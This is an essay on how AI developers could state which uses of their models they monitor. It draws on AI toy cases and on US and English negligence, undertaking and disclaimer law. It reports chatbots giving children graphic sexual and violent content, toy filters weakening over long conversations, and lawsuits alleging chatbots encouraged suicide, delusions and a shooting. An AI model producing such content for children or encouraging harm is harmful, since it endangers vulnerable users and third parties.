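# How AI developers should state which uses of their models they monitor

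## Who stands between an AI developer and the people its models affect

An AI developer is a company that trains a model and first makes it available, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. Some people use the model in the developer's own app. Others encounter it in another company's product or service, such as a bank's help desk, a tutoring service or a toy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes such models as general-purpose technologies that can power many downstream applications, and it lists the effects of those applications among the topics on which the public has too little information. Developers publish rules, usually called a usage policy, on what people may do with their models. Several also say that they monitor use, which means that software or staff check what people do with a model for breaches of the rules or for harm. Outsiders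 often cannot tell which uses this monitoring covers. A monitoring statement is a public document that would tell them which uses a developer monitors, how it monitors them, and which uses it does not monitor.

The case of a plush cat shows why someone would want an AI developer to state which uses of its models it monitors. In November 2026 the American broadcaster NBC News published a test of the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a toy advertised as offering "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" to children as young as three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that the cat gave NBC's testers graphic accounts of massacres and a definition of gang rape. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores, and Amazon later did the same. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade press article *Изнасилования, массовые казни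 и возрастной ценз от трех лет*, writes that the testers were adults and that NBC's published results include no such conversation with a real child.

Before the story broke, a parent could have read on Contixo's website that the toy cat runs on ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes. OpenAI prohibits any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. A year earlier, after trouble with a different toy, an OpenAI spokesperson said that these rules bind every developer using its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models) and that "we monitor and enforce them" (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). The parent could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was monitoring the cat.

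Perhaps somebody does, but that depends on how the cat connects to its model, which the parent cannot find out. Antipov reports that even the model's exact version remained unknown. The words "runs on ChatGPT" on a product page could describe an account with OpenAI itself, an account with a cloud company that offers OpenAI's models, or a subscription to some service in between. If the maker uses the name loosely, they could also describe a model that its supplier downloaded for free.

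### The parties in the chain

When a child speaks to a toy of this kind, a microphone picks up the words and the toy sends them over the home's wifi to a server. Software there typically turns the speech into text and adds the toy maker's instructions, such as to act like a friendly cat and keep to subjects fit for a small child. Both then go to a language model. The model's reply comes back along the same path, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

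Contixo is the integrator, the business that builds a developer's model into its own product. (OpenAI and its competitors tend to call such customers "developers", but here that word always means the company that trained the model.) An integrator may buy the talking part ready-made from another firm, so one toy can have two integrators. A host or a gateway may also stand between the integrator and the developer. A host, often a cloud provider, runs the model for customers on its own machines. A gateway passes its users' requests on to one or more developers' models. Retailers decide whether the toy reaches a home, and Amazon now says that it approves brands of AI toys before they may sell, but a retailer has no part in the toy's conversations after the sale.

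The end user of a talking toy is the child. The parent has dealt with a shop, and perhaps with the toy maker's app, but may never have agreed to anything with the company whose AI model the toy uses. The family may not even know which company that is. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires makers of consumer chatbots to tell users they are interacting with an AI, but not to mention Anthropic or its model, Claude.

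AI toys can also affect bystanders, such as a visiting friend or a grandparent. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, found in 2026 that two products, the Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode that its maker says prevents new photographs. In an interview with Giella (2026) for *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, R.J. Cross, who led the research, warned parents that recordings may go to the toy maker, "probably" to the AI company behind the toy, and possibly to other companies.

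Cross rightly meant this as a warning about privacy, but it also describes what protection would require, since a developer that never receives a toy's conversations cannot notice when one goes wrong. A bystander who doesn't want the developer to receive conversations from the home therefore conflicts with a parent who wants it to step in.

"Third party" will mean anyone who has no contract with the developer but may suffer harm or rely on its oversight. This includes bystanders and many end users, such as this child. The group is large. In a survey of parents for Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), nearly half had bought or considered buying an AI toy.

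### Six routes from a model to a person

Who can monitor a use depends mostly on where the model runs. Requests are normally encrypted while they cross the internet, but they usually have to be decrypted before a model can process them, so whoever controls the machines can in principle read the inputs and outputs. Special hardware can hide a computation even from the machine's operator, but this is uncommon.

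| Route | How it works | Who runs the machines | Who could in principle read the traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own app | A person types or talks to the model in the developer's product | The developer, often on rented servers | The developer |
| Developer's API | An integrator's software sends requests to the developer | The developer, often on rented servers | The integrator and the developer |
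| Cloud host | The integrator buys access to the model from a cloud company | Usually the host | The integrator and the host; the developer only if the arrangement gives it access |
| Gateway | A service relays the integrator's requests to a model elsewhere | The gateway runs the relay; a developer or host runs the model | The integrator, the gateway and whoever runs the model |
| Closed government network | An agency uses the model on a network cut off from the public internet | The agency or its contractor | The agency and its contractor; the developer only if the agency lets it in |
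| Downloaded weights | Anyone copies the model's trained parameters and runs them | Whoever downloaded them, or a company they hire | Whoever runs the copy; the developer has no view of it |

The last column describes the capacity to monitor, which a party may not use. A developer may have agreed to zero data retention, meaning it does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them, which leaves little to examine later. A host may have promised its customers not to read their data. At the volumes involved, software does most of any checking, and people look at a small part of what it flags.

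Reading the traffic also does not reveal who is at the other end. If the cat does use OpenAI's API, OpenAI would receive text under an account in the name of Contixo, or of a supplier that the parent has never heard of. It would have to infer that a three-year-old was speaking from the toy maker's instructions, if they mention children, or from the pattern of questions. A gateway can make the user harder to identify, because requests from many unrelated products may arrive under the gateway's own account. Hosts and gateways differ in how much information they pass on.

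Outsiders have even less information. OpenAI cut off the toy maker FoloToy in November 2025, yet FoloToy afterwards still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access remained revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore offers three guesses at the explanation. FoloToy's claim may be false, as PIRG noted, or the company may have opened a new account under another name, or it may be running one of the open-weight models that OpenAI lets anyone download. With a new account, the toy's conversations would pass through OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI could find and stop them. With a downloaded model, OpenAI would not receive the conversations and would have no access to withdraw. A parent could not tell from the toy which of the two it was using.

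### A rule, a check and a response

"They have rules about children" and "they watch for this" describe separate activities, and a company can do one without the other, even though the two statements sound like much the same reassurance.

Google forbids integrators to use its AI in products intended for minors, according to Landymore, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose makers claim to use Gemini, Google's model. Google may not look for such toys, or it may have looked and missed these five. It may know about them and not have acted. The toys may reach Gemini by a route that Google cannot monitor, or the makers may be lying about which model they use. Nobody can tell from the rule which of these explanations is true.

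The rules can also depend on how a person reaches the model. OpenAI says publicly that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, as Senator Duckworth's office (2026) has pointed out. That limit applies to people who use ChatGPT itself. Several makers of children's toys build on OpenAI's models with its permission, and OpenAI has said the toy companies are responsible for keeping minors safe in those products. Cross thinks this is indefensible. In her view, companies that have released no child-safe version of their own chatbots are leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties". Whether or not she is right, a parent who has heard only of the age limit will misunderstand which rules apply to the toy.

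Monitoring means checking whether people follow the rules. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual content involving a minor. Classifiers suit rules about content, because the breach is in the text, but they suit rules about a product's purpose much less well. A bedtime story written for a prohibited toy looks like any other bedtime story. To catch that breach, someone has to find out what the customer is selling, either by asking at sign-up (which most developers barely did when PIRG tried it) or by looking at what is in the shops. A developer's statement that it monitors use can therefore be true of one rule and mean almost nothing for another on the same page.

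People also mistake guardrails for monitoring. A guardrail is a limit built into the product, such as an instruction to refuse certain subjects, and it can fail without anyone noticing. In a separate risk assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found that all the toys it examined had guardrails around sensitive topics, yet 27% of their outputs were unsuitable for children. Trying a toy before sale can't replace monitoring either. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the filters on two toys, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent or retailer who tried either toy for five minutes might have found nothing wrong.

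Enforcement is what a company does once it has found a breach. Anthropic says it may warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG published what FoloToy's teddy bear would talk about. The suspension shows that OpenAI will act on a breach once someone makes it public. It is weak evidence that OpenAI's own checks would have found the bear, and it doesn't show whether they had already flagged it.

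Companies along the chain also have different powers to enforce. Retailers can stop selling the plush cat, but, as Antipov observes, taking a product off a website is not a recall, and children keep the cats they already have. Silencing those cats requires cutting their connection to the model. The toy maker can do that, and so can whoever runs the model or relays the requests, if they know which account to close.

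Public pledges also offer reassurance. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced that the company signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2026 and committed $2 million to research. The research may well lead to safer products, but such a pledge gives toy makers no instructions and doesn't commit the company that signs it to examine any particular toy.

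A company can extend its rules to a new route to its models by adding a sentence to its terms, but to monitor that route it needs access to the traffic, or at least reports from someone who has it. Even a careful reader of Anthropic's policy could naturally assume that the company's monitoring extends as far as its rules. The policy applies to people who use the company's own apps, customers on its API, those who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products that contain Claude. Further down, Anthropic states that its Safeguards Team "implements detection and monitoring to enforce our Usage Policy", without distinguishing between those routes.

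What a developer legally owes the people at the far end of the chain depends on whether it has a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. A company that carelessly harms someone may have to compensate them, but generally only if it owed them this duty. In the case of the child with the plush cat, it is uncertain whether the developer owes a duty at all, and whether its public statements about monitoring can change the answer.

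## How saying "we monitor" can create a duty of care

Suppose a toy like the plush cat told a child something that led to an injury, and the family sued the model's developer. The most likely claim would be negligence, and the family would have to prove four elements. The developer must have owed the child a duty of care. It must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company in its position would. The breach must have caused the injury, which means roughly that proper care would have prevented it and that the injury was not a freakish result. Finally, the child must have suffered a kind of damage that courts compensate, which includes physical injury but often excludes distress and lost money. Because the family must prove every element, a judge who finds no duty can end the case without considering how well the developer's monitoring worked.

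A duty of care is often so obvious that nobody disputes it, like the one drivers owe to other people on the road. The question is harder when the harm depends on someone else's choices, as when a toy maker puts a general-purpose model into a toy for three-year-olds. American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not legislation, but courts adopt its sections, sometimes word for word. Under section 315, nobody has to stop a third person from physically harming someone else unless a special relation exists. The standard example is custody, such as a hospital's custody of a patient. A county invoked section 315 before the Arizona Court of Appeals (1989) to argue that it did not have to control the businesses it regulated.

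A knife maker must make the knife properly and warn of hidden dangers, but it doesn't have to supervise how buyers use it. A model developer can make much the same argument about its customers. The comparison works fairly well for a downloaded model, but less well for an API, because the developer processes every request on its own machines and could stop. Even so, being able to help doesn't usually create a duty to help. In most American states, a passer-by has no legal duty to pull a drowning stranger from a pond, even if they could do it easily.

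### When someone takes on a protective task

If the passer-by starts the rescue, and others on the bank put down their ropes because she seems to have it in hand, she is no longer free to walk away whenever she likes. Lawyers call this an undertaking. Section 323 of the Restatement covers services to the person who is then hurt. As a Kansas court explained in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, someone who undertakes services, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person is liable for physical harm that results from a lack of reasonable care, but only if the carelessness increased the risk or the person was harmed because they relied on the undertaking.

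Section 324A extends the rule to people outside the arrangement, and it matters more for AI developers, whose customers are mostly companies. The text, which Kansas adopted and which appears in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, concerns services to one party that the provider should recognise as necessary for a third person's protection. The third person can recover for physical harm on any one of three grounds:

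- (a) the provider's carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- (b) the provider had undertaken to perform a duty that its client owed to the third person; or
- (c) the harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the undertaking.

These grounds matter only if there was an undertaking. Kansas courts require evidence that the defendant "did more than act" and, by affirmative action, assumed an obligation or intended to render services for another's benefit. Words alone may not be enough. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there would be no alcohol at his party, guests allegedly drank anyway, and one guest's family sued after his death. The court found no voluntary undertaking because the parents had stated an intention but done nothing to carry it out. An action can be enough even if the defendant had no legal obligation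 to take it. In an earlier case about a housing authority that hired guards although it had no duty to protect people on its premises from crime, the Illinois Supreme Court cited its own decision holding an insurer liable for carelessly performing a free service.

The Restatement (Third), which the Institute wrote to replace this part of the older text, restates the two rules as sections 42 and 43. The service no longer has to be "necessary" for someone's protection, as long as the provider knows, or has reason to know, that it will reduce a risk of physical harm. Monitoring meets this test more easily, because a classifier that catches some abuse reduces risk even if nobody would call it necessary. The newer text also counts reliance by people other than the client and the victim. Under its commentary, a promise can be an undertaking if someone relies on it, which the older text left undecided.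 *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) records the Institute's statement that the new volume supersedes the old divisions, but the statement doesn't bind courts, and many still apply section 324A.

### A developer that says it monitors its API

If a developer tells the public it monitors API traffic and a toy maker builds on the API, the developer's best argument against a duty of care would be a threshold one: it checks traffic to enforce its own contracts and protect its own reputation, not as a service to toy makers or children. Anthropic's wording supports that argument because it describes monitoring as a means "to enforce our Usage Policy". OpenAI's assurance that "we monitor and enforce" its rules supports it less strongly, because the company was responding to concerns about toys.

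*Roe* also helps the developer. The Kansas court held that a state agency's duty to investigate reports of child abuse is owed to the public at large. The agency owes a duty to a particular child only if it takes one on through an affirmative act or agreement. If an agency charged with investigating these reports owes individual children no duty by default, a company that scans billions of requests has a good case that it owes individual users none either. That case is weaker if a parent reports a particular toy and the company replies that it is dealing with the matter.

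If a court found an undertaking, the family would still struggle to show that it increased the risk. The Restatement (Third) compares the risk with what it would have been had the defendant never started, and a monitor that misses everything leaves the child at the same risk as having no monitor. This ground fits better when the monitoring itself does harm, for example when an automatic block cuts off a counselling app during a crisis without offering the user another source of help.

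The second ground depends on whether the developer has taken over the duty that the toy maker surely owes the child. Developers' terms generally leave responsibility for the product with the integrator, and OpenAI takes the same position on toys. But a developer that sold a moderation service as a replacement for the customer's own checks would be much more exposed to liability. It would then resemble a safety consultant, and the California Court of Appeal has treated section 324A as the framework for deciding when a consultant hired by an employer owes a duty to the employer's workers.

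A public statement has most effect through reliance. A toy maker might decide against hiring moderators because it believes that the developer is watching, and a parent might buy the toy for the same reason. The child herself does not rely on the statement, and courts have disagreed about whether she must. In *Daugherty v. Fuller Engineering Service Corp* the majority required reliance by the injured person, while a dissenting judge pointed to the Restatement's comment that reliance by the client is enough. Georgia's courts had split over a similar question about insurers until the state's supreme court, in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), adopted section 324A as the majority rule. The *Daugherty* dissent has the better reading of the text, and on that reading a toy maker's misplaced trust could support a claim by a child who has never heard of the developer. The claimant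 would still have to prove that the toy maker gave up a precaution it would otherwise have taken, such as hiring moderators.

A company that finds a danger and doesn't warn the people at risk hasn't necessarily breached a duty to them. In the Pennsylvania case *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* (2011), an engineering firm tested emissions from a beryllium plant in 1971 and 1982 and found them above federal limits. The firm told the owners but not the government or the neighbours. When a neighbour who had developed lung disease sued under section 324A, the trial court ruled for the firm without a trial. A developer that flags a toy's conversations but emails only the toy maker has done something similar.

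These sections also cover only physical harm. A child who is distressed but not physically hurt by a toy's graphic sexual talk would need some other claim.

### Assumption of responsibility in English law

English courts approach similar questions by asking whether the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant. The starting point is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (House of Lords, 1963). An advertising agency had its bank ask Heller, the bank of its client Easipower, whether Easipower could pay its bills. Heller gave a favourable reference, Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The Lords held that a careless statement can make the speaker liable even for purely financial loss, if the speaker assumed responsibility for the statement and the other party reasonably relied on it. Heller escaped liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility" (the law of disclaimers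 governs when such words work).

In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in a company, relying partly on its audited accounts, and later alleged that the accounts had hidden a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor. A careless statement generally creates a duty only if the speaker knows that it will reach the claimant, or an identifiable class that includes the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant is likely to rely on it. *Caparo* is also known for three broader requirements: foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship, and a result that is fair, just and reasonable. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court said that judges should start from established categories of duty and extend them cautiously, rather than use these requirements as a checklist in every case.

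A parent who reads "we monitor" on a developer's website looks a lot like the investor in *Caparo*. An email from the developer promising a toy maker that it will check the toy's traffic for sexual content looks more like Heller's reference. Carrying out the monitoring may not be enough to create a duty of care. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), neighbours harassed two children for years while the council's social workers looked into the children's situation. The Supreme Court held that investigating and monitoring the family's position was not, by itself, a service on which the family could be expected to rely. An English claimant would want evidence of something more specific between the developer and the people at risk.

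### What courts have done with safety promises

The closest American cases concern social media, and a federal statute complicates them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had put nude pictures of her on a fake profile. A Yahoo director promised by phone to have it removed, but nothing happened. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected her claim for negligent undertaking because removing posts is something publishers do, and section 230 protects it. But the court allowed a claim for promissory estoppel, a rule that lets a court enforce a promise someone relied on even if they paid nothing for it.

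The same court extended that reasoning in a case about an anonymous messaging app for teenagers. According to Judge Siler's opinion in *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc* (2024), Yolo told every new user that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. It had about ten million active users and no more than ten staff. Carson Bride, a teenager who received a stream of humiliating messages, searched for a way to unmask the senders and then killed himself. Another child asked Yolo to identify senders and got no response. Siler wrote that section 230 does not immunise companies "from breaking their promises". The judges held that the statute barred the claims that the app was dangerously designed, but not the claims that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do.

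That ruling got the families past section 230, but they still lost. Yolo had stopped defending itself, so the trial court heard only the families' side. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230*, quotes the two orders that followed. The judge refused a default judgment in March 2026 and dismissed the case in May. The judge found terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce. Yolo had addressed its warnings to bullies ("you will be banned"), so victims could not treat them as promises to themselves. The judge also did not find it plausible that the families were justified in relying on them.

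Developers' usage policies have the same weaknesses as promises, since they too address rule-breakers and use broad terms. But the statement "We monitor and enforce them" describes what the company does now, without conditions. That makes it closer to the kind of claim the judge contrasted with Yolo's, such as "this moisturizer is oil-free". A court might still find it too general. In *First Amendment Doesn't Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*, Goldman points to the Ninth Circuit's later decision in *Doe v. Grindr*, where the phrase "safe and secure environment" merely described the dating app's moderation policy. He says he cannot tell what the court's law now is.

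Section 230 may also protect AI developers less than it protected Yahoo. The statute covers information that somebody else provides, but a toy's answer comes from the model. If a court treats that answer as the developer's own content, a plaintiff could bring the undertaking claim that failed in *Barnes*.

### A supplier with no promise to break

The fullest ruling so far on a company further up the supply chain was not based on a promise. It came from a federal court in Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a case about the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who shot himself after months of intimate conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on language models. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) quotes a Google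 spokesperson as saying that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any component of the app.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Under the Florida rule she applied, a component's supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Using technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. But Garcia alleged that the model had begun at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing. Conway distinguished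 an earlier case in which designing car seats in collaboration with the car maker did not count as substantial participation.

An ordinary API supplier is probably closer to the seat maker. It sells much the same model to thousands of customers and may never talk to most of them. A developer whose engineers help a toy maker tune the model for a toy, or write the toy's safety instructions, is closer to what Garcia alleged.

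On negligence, Conway was not persuaded that control over the app amounted to custody of the boy, but she found a duty on another ground. Florida's courts recognise a duty whenever a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others that the defendant is in a position to control. She found that releasing the app to the public met that test. The ruling is a limited guide for suppliers because she referred to "Defendants" together and did not separately examine what Google could have controlled. Other states may define duty more narrowly than Florida.

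Google and Character.AI settled this and other families' suits in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the case ended before the court reached the merits, and that courts had adopted no general theory of duty for generative AI.

The 2026 litigation against OpenAI has not yet produced a ruling on duty of care. California brought its twelve state suits before one judge in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The coordination order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also paused challenges to the pleadings, which postponed any ruling on duty. By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif.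 judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers expected 50 or more.

Most of these suits concern people who used ChatGPT themselves. Whether a developer owes a duty to people who never used it is a harder question. ChatGPT allegedly fed the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge refused OpenAI's request to wait for the state case. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that a model that encourages harm to others raises a question "not necessarily coextensive" with the one raised by a model that encourages self-harm. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Adams or Soelberg.

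The question arises more directly in a Florida case, where a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if the widow wins on duty, she will have to prove causation, which is likely to decide negligence claims of this sort, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

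### When a claim of monitoring is deceptive

A company that falsely claims to monitor can face legal action even if it owes no duty of care. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. If a company aims at a particular group, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed.

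If a developer says "we monitor use of our models" and checks nothing, the claim is deceptive. More likely, the developer checks its own API but doesn't receive the traffic that goes through a cloud host. Its statement may then be literally true, but a reasonable reader could take it to cover every route to the model. The FTC looks at the overall impression, and omitting a fact that readers need to understand a claim can mislead them. Materiality would be easy to show for a toy maker choosing a supplier, and fairly easy for a parent choosing a toy. The developer could answer that it wrote the statement for business customers who know how hosting works, but that answer is weaker if a spokesperson repeats the claim to a newspaper.

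The FTC has previously acted against a company that overstated its checking, the privacy certifier TRUSTe. But families cannot sue under the federal statute, so they must use state laws, which often have stricter requirements. The Florida law at issue in *Garcia* requires proof that the deception caused actual damage. Conway also let the claim under that law proceed, based on chatbot characters that insisted they were real people.

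### Whether the law rewards silence

A cautious company lawyer could unfortunately conclude from this that a developer is safer saying nothing about monitoring. A silent developer starts from the rule that nobody must control strangers, and it has made no promise for anyone to rely on and no claim for the FTC to test. If it does describe its safeguards, a future claimant can quote whatever it publishes. Goldman makes much the same objection to the Yolo decision in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, arguing that plaintiffs who cannot sue over a company's moderation can now sue over what it said about its moderation, and that even weak claims cost money to defeat.

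American law has discouraged services from moderating content before. In the 1990s a New York court held a message board responsible for its users' posts because it had deleted some offensive posts and not others. As Siler recounts, services then faced a "grim choice" between filtering imperfectly and not filtering at all, and Congress passed section 230 to remove that choice. If section 230 does not cover a model's own output, AI developers may face a similar choice with no statute to protect them.

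The argument is right that a parent cannot rely on a statement nobody made, but silence protects a developer less than it seems to. An undertaking can arise from conduct, so a developer that monitors a toy maker's traffic, and says so only in its contract with the toy maker, may still have given one. A duty based on increasing the risk or taking over another's duty doesn't require a public statement either. In Florida at least, a foreseeable risk that the defendant can control may be enough for a duty, and after two years of news stories about talking toys, a developer would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Product liability doesn't depend on a promise, so if a court accepts that a model is a product, a family can argue that it was defective whatever the developer said about monitoring.

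Developers can hardly stay completely silent, because they already publish usage policies and sell their models partly on safety. Saying nothing about monitoring can mislead people when a developer also makes claims like those.

A developer may reduce its legal risk more by not monitoring its users than by keeping quiet about monitoring them. In *Garcia*, the claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and carelessness in failing to find out would not have been enough. OpenAI's defence in the Florida State case, that it could not have known, becomes harder to make the more closely a company watches its users. It is harder still when the company has already acted on what it saw, as OpenAI had when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the shooting there. This gives developers an incentive to monitor less, which no wording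 of a monitoring statement will remove. Negligence law partly offsets that incentive because it also covers what a reasonable company would have discovered, but only once a court has found a duty.

The Yolo dismissal adds an incentive to be vague. Yolo's warnings failed as promises partly because the meaning of "inappropriate usage" was unclear. If a developer says it runs classifiers for sexual content involving minors on all of its own API traffic, and on no traffic through cloud hosts, a court could hold it to that statement. But the court would also have much less reason to find that the developer undertook to monitor traffic through those hosts. The remaining risks are that the statement is false or that the developer does the work carelessly, and the developer controls both.

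## What a disclaimer can and cannot remove

A disclaimer is a statement meant to prevent or limit legal responsibility. A lawyer who has read the Yolo rulings will probably want a monitoring statement to end with one saying that the developer accepts no responsibility to anyone. Companies that supply AI models already disclaim liability for what happens when somebody else modifies them (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025). Developers' terms tend to mix disclaimers with sentences that sound similar but have a different legal effect.

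| Statement | What it does | Effect on someone who never signed anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We owe you nothing" | Tries to exclude liability | Can defeat a claim for financial loss if the person knew of it before relying on the developer; in the UK, cannot defeat a claim for death or injury caused by negligence |
| "We do not check this" | States a fact | Binds nobody, but changes what people can reasonably rely on, provided it is true |
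| "Do not use it for this" | Limits the intended use | Does not bind them, but can change what the developer owes, especially under EU law |
| "The customer is responsible" | Allocates a task by contract | Does not bind them; an injured outsider can still sue either company |

If a toy maker agrees with the developer to be responsible for child safety, the developer may be able to make the toy maker pay any damages, depending on the contract. The agreement doesn't bind an injured child, whose family can sue whichever company they have a case against. If the toy maker has gone out of business, the developer may have to bear the loss itself. The agreement still helps the developer in an American undertaking claim, because it is evidence that the developer never took over the toy maker's duty to the child.

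A developer can state that it does not check a particular use, and nobody else has to agree. A toy maker who reads that statement can hire moderators. If it doesn't, it will struggle to argue that it was relying on the developer. But if a developer says it does not check traffic through cloud hosts and then runs classifiers on some of it, the statement is false, and the developer may have undertaken the checking anyway.

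### How a notice can prevent a duty

Heller, the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, escaped liability because it had given its reference to the advertising agency's bank "without responsibility". Campbell's *The Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* quotes Heller's own note of the telephone call, which shows that the agency's bank had asked for the information on those terms. Heller charged nothing for it. Lord Devlin reasoned that nobody can voluntarily undertake a responsibility while declaring that they are not doing so. On this view, the notice prevented a duty from arising rather than excusing Heller for breaching one.

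In the same case Lord Reid said that a reasonable person who realises that someone is trusting their skill can decline to answer, answer with a clear qualification, or answer without one. Someone who answers without one accepts some responsibility for the answer. Suppose a toy maker emails a developer to ask whether it will catch sexual content in the toy's conversations. The developer could give a clearly qualified answer by replying that its classifiers check the traffic but miss some things, and that the toy maker must not use them in place of its own checks.

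Heller's notice worked in favourable conditions, because both sides were businesses and the notice came with the information. A paragraph in a developer's online terms is much weaker evidence against a parent who has never seen them, and weaker still against a three-year-old.

### Death, injury and the Unfair Contract Terms Act

Parliament restricted such notices in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Under section 2, a business cannot use a contract term or a notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. For other kinds of loss, it can do so only if the term or notice is reasonable. Consumers are now covered separately by the *Unfair terms* part of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which contains the same bar on excluding liability for death and injury and counts any impairment of someone's mental condition as an injury. Under both statutes,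 merely knowing about a notice doesn't mean a person has accepted the risk.

*Hedley Byrne* seemed to let businesses avoid the 1977 Act. A business could argue that its notice prevented a duty from arising, so it had no liability to exclude and the Act didn't apply. The Court of Appeal accepted this argument in a case about a council's valuation of a house. The House of Lords rejected it in 1989, when it decided that case together with a similar one. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* contains the speeches.

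Jean Smith paid her building society £36.89 towards a valuation of a modest house in Norwich. The surveyor noticed that someone had removed the chimney breasts on the first floor but did not check what was holding up the chimneys. His firm reported that the house needed no essential repairs. Smith, like most buyers of such houses, relied on the report despite its disclaimer in red lettering. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof.

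Lord Templeman said that the Court of Appeal's reading would "emasculate the Act". Lord Griffiths replaced that reading with a test in which a court must first ask whether the defendant would have owed a duty of care without the notice. If so, the notice is an attempt to exclude liability, and the Act applies.

The test distinguishes a statement that a developer owes no duty from a statement that it does not monitor a use. Suppose a developer has promised a toy maker that it screens the toy's conversations, but its terms disclaim any duty to anyone. An English court would ignore the terms and ask whether the promise and the screening created a duty. If they did, the terms could not defeat a claim for injury. Suppose instead that the developer has never screened the conversations or suggested that it does, and states that it doesn't. If the court ignored that statement, it would still find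 no promise or screening, and the Act, which prevents a business from excluding a duty, does not create one.

A sentence such as "we monitor use of our models, but not through cloud hosts" is harder to classify. A claimant could argue that the second half excludes a duty that the first half would have created. A court should probably read both halves together as a description of what the developer does. The claimant's argument is stronger if "we monitor" is on the developer's safety page and the exception is in a contract the public never sees.

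Smith's loss was damage to property, so the surveyors could have kept their disclaimer if it was reasonable. Lord Griffiths listed four matters that courts should always consider:

- whether the parties had equal bargaining power;
- whether the claimant could practicably have got the advice elsewhere, given the cost and time;
- how difficult the task was;
- what the practical consequences would be, including who could bear the loss or insure against it.

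The surveyors lost on all of these. Checking for an unsupported chimney was simple, and insurance could spread the cost of mistakes across all buyers. A developer would have a stronger argument about difficulty if its monitoring had failed to detect that an ordinary bedtime story came from a prohibited toy. Its argument would be weaker if the monitoring had missed graphic sexual text, which classifiers are built to find.

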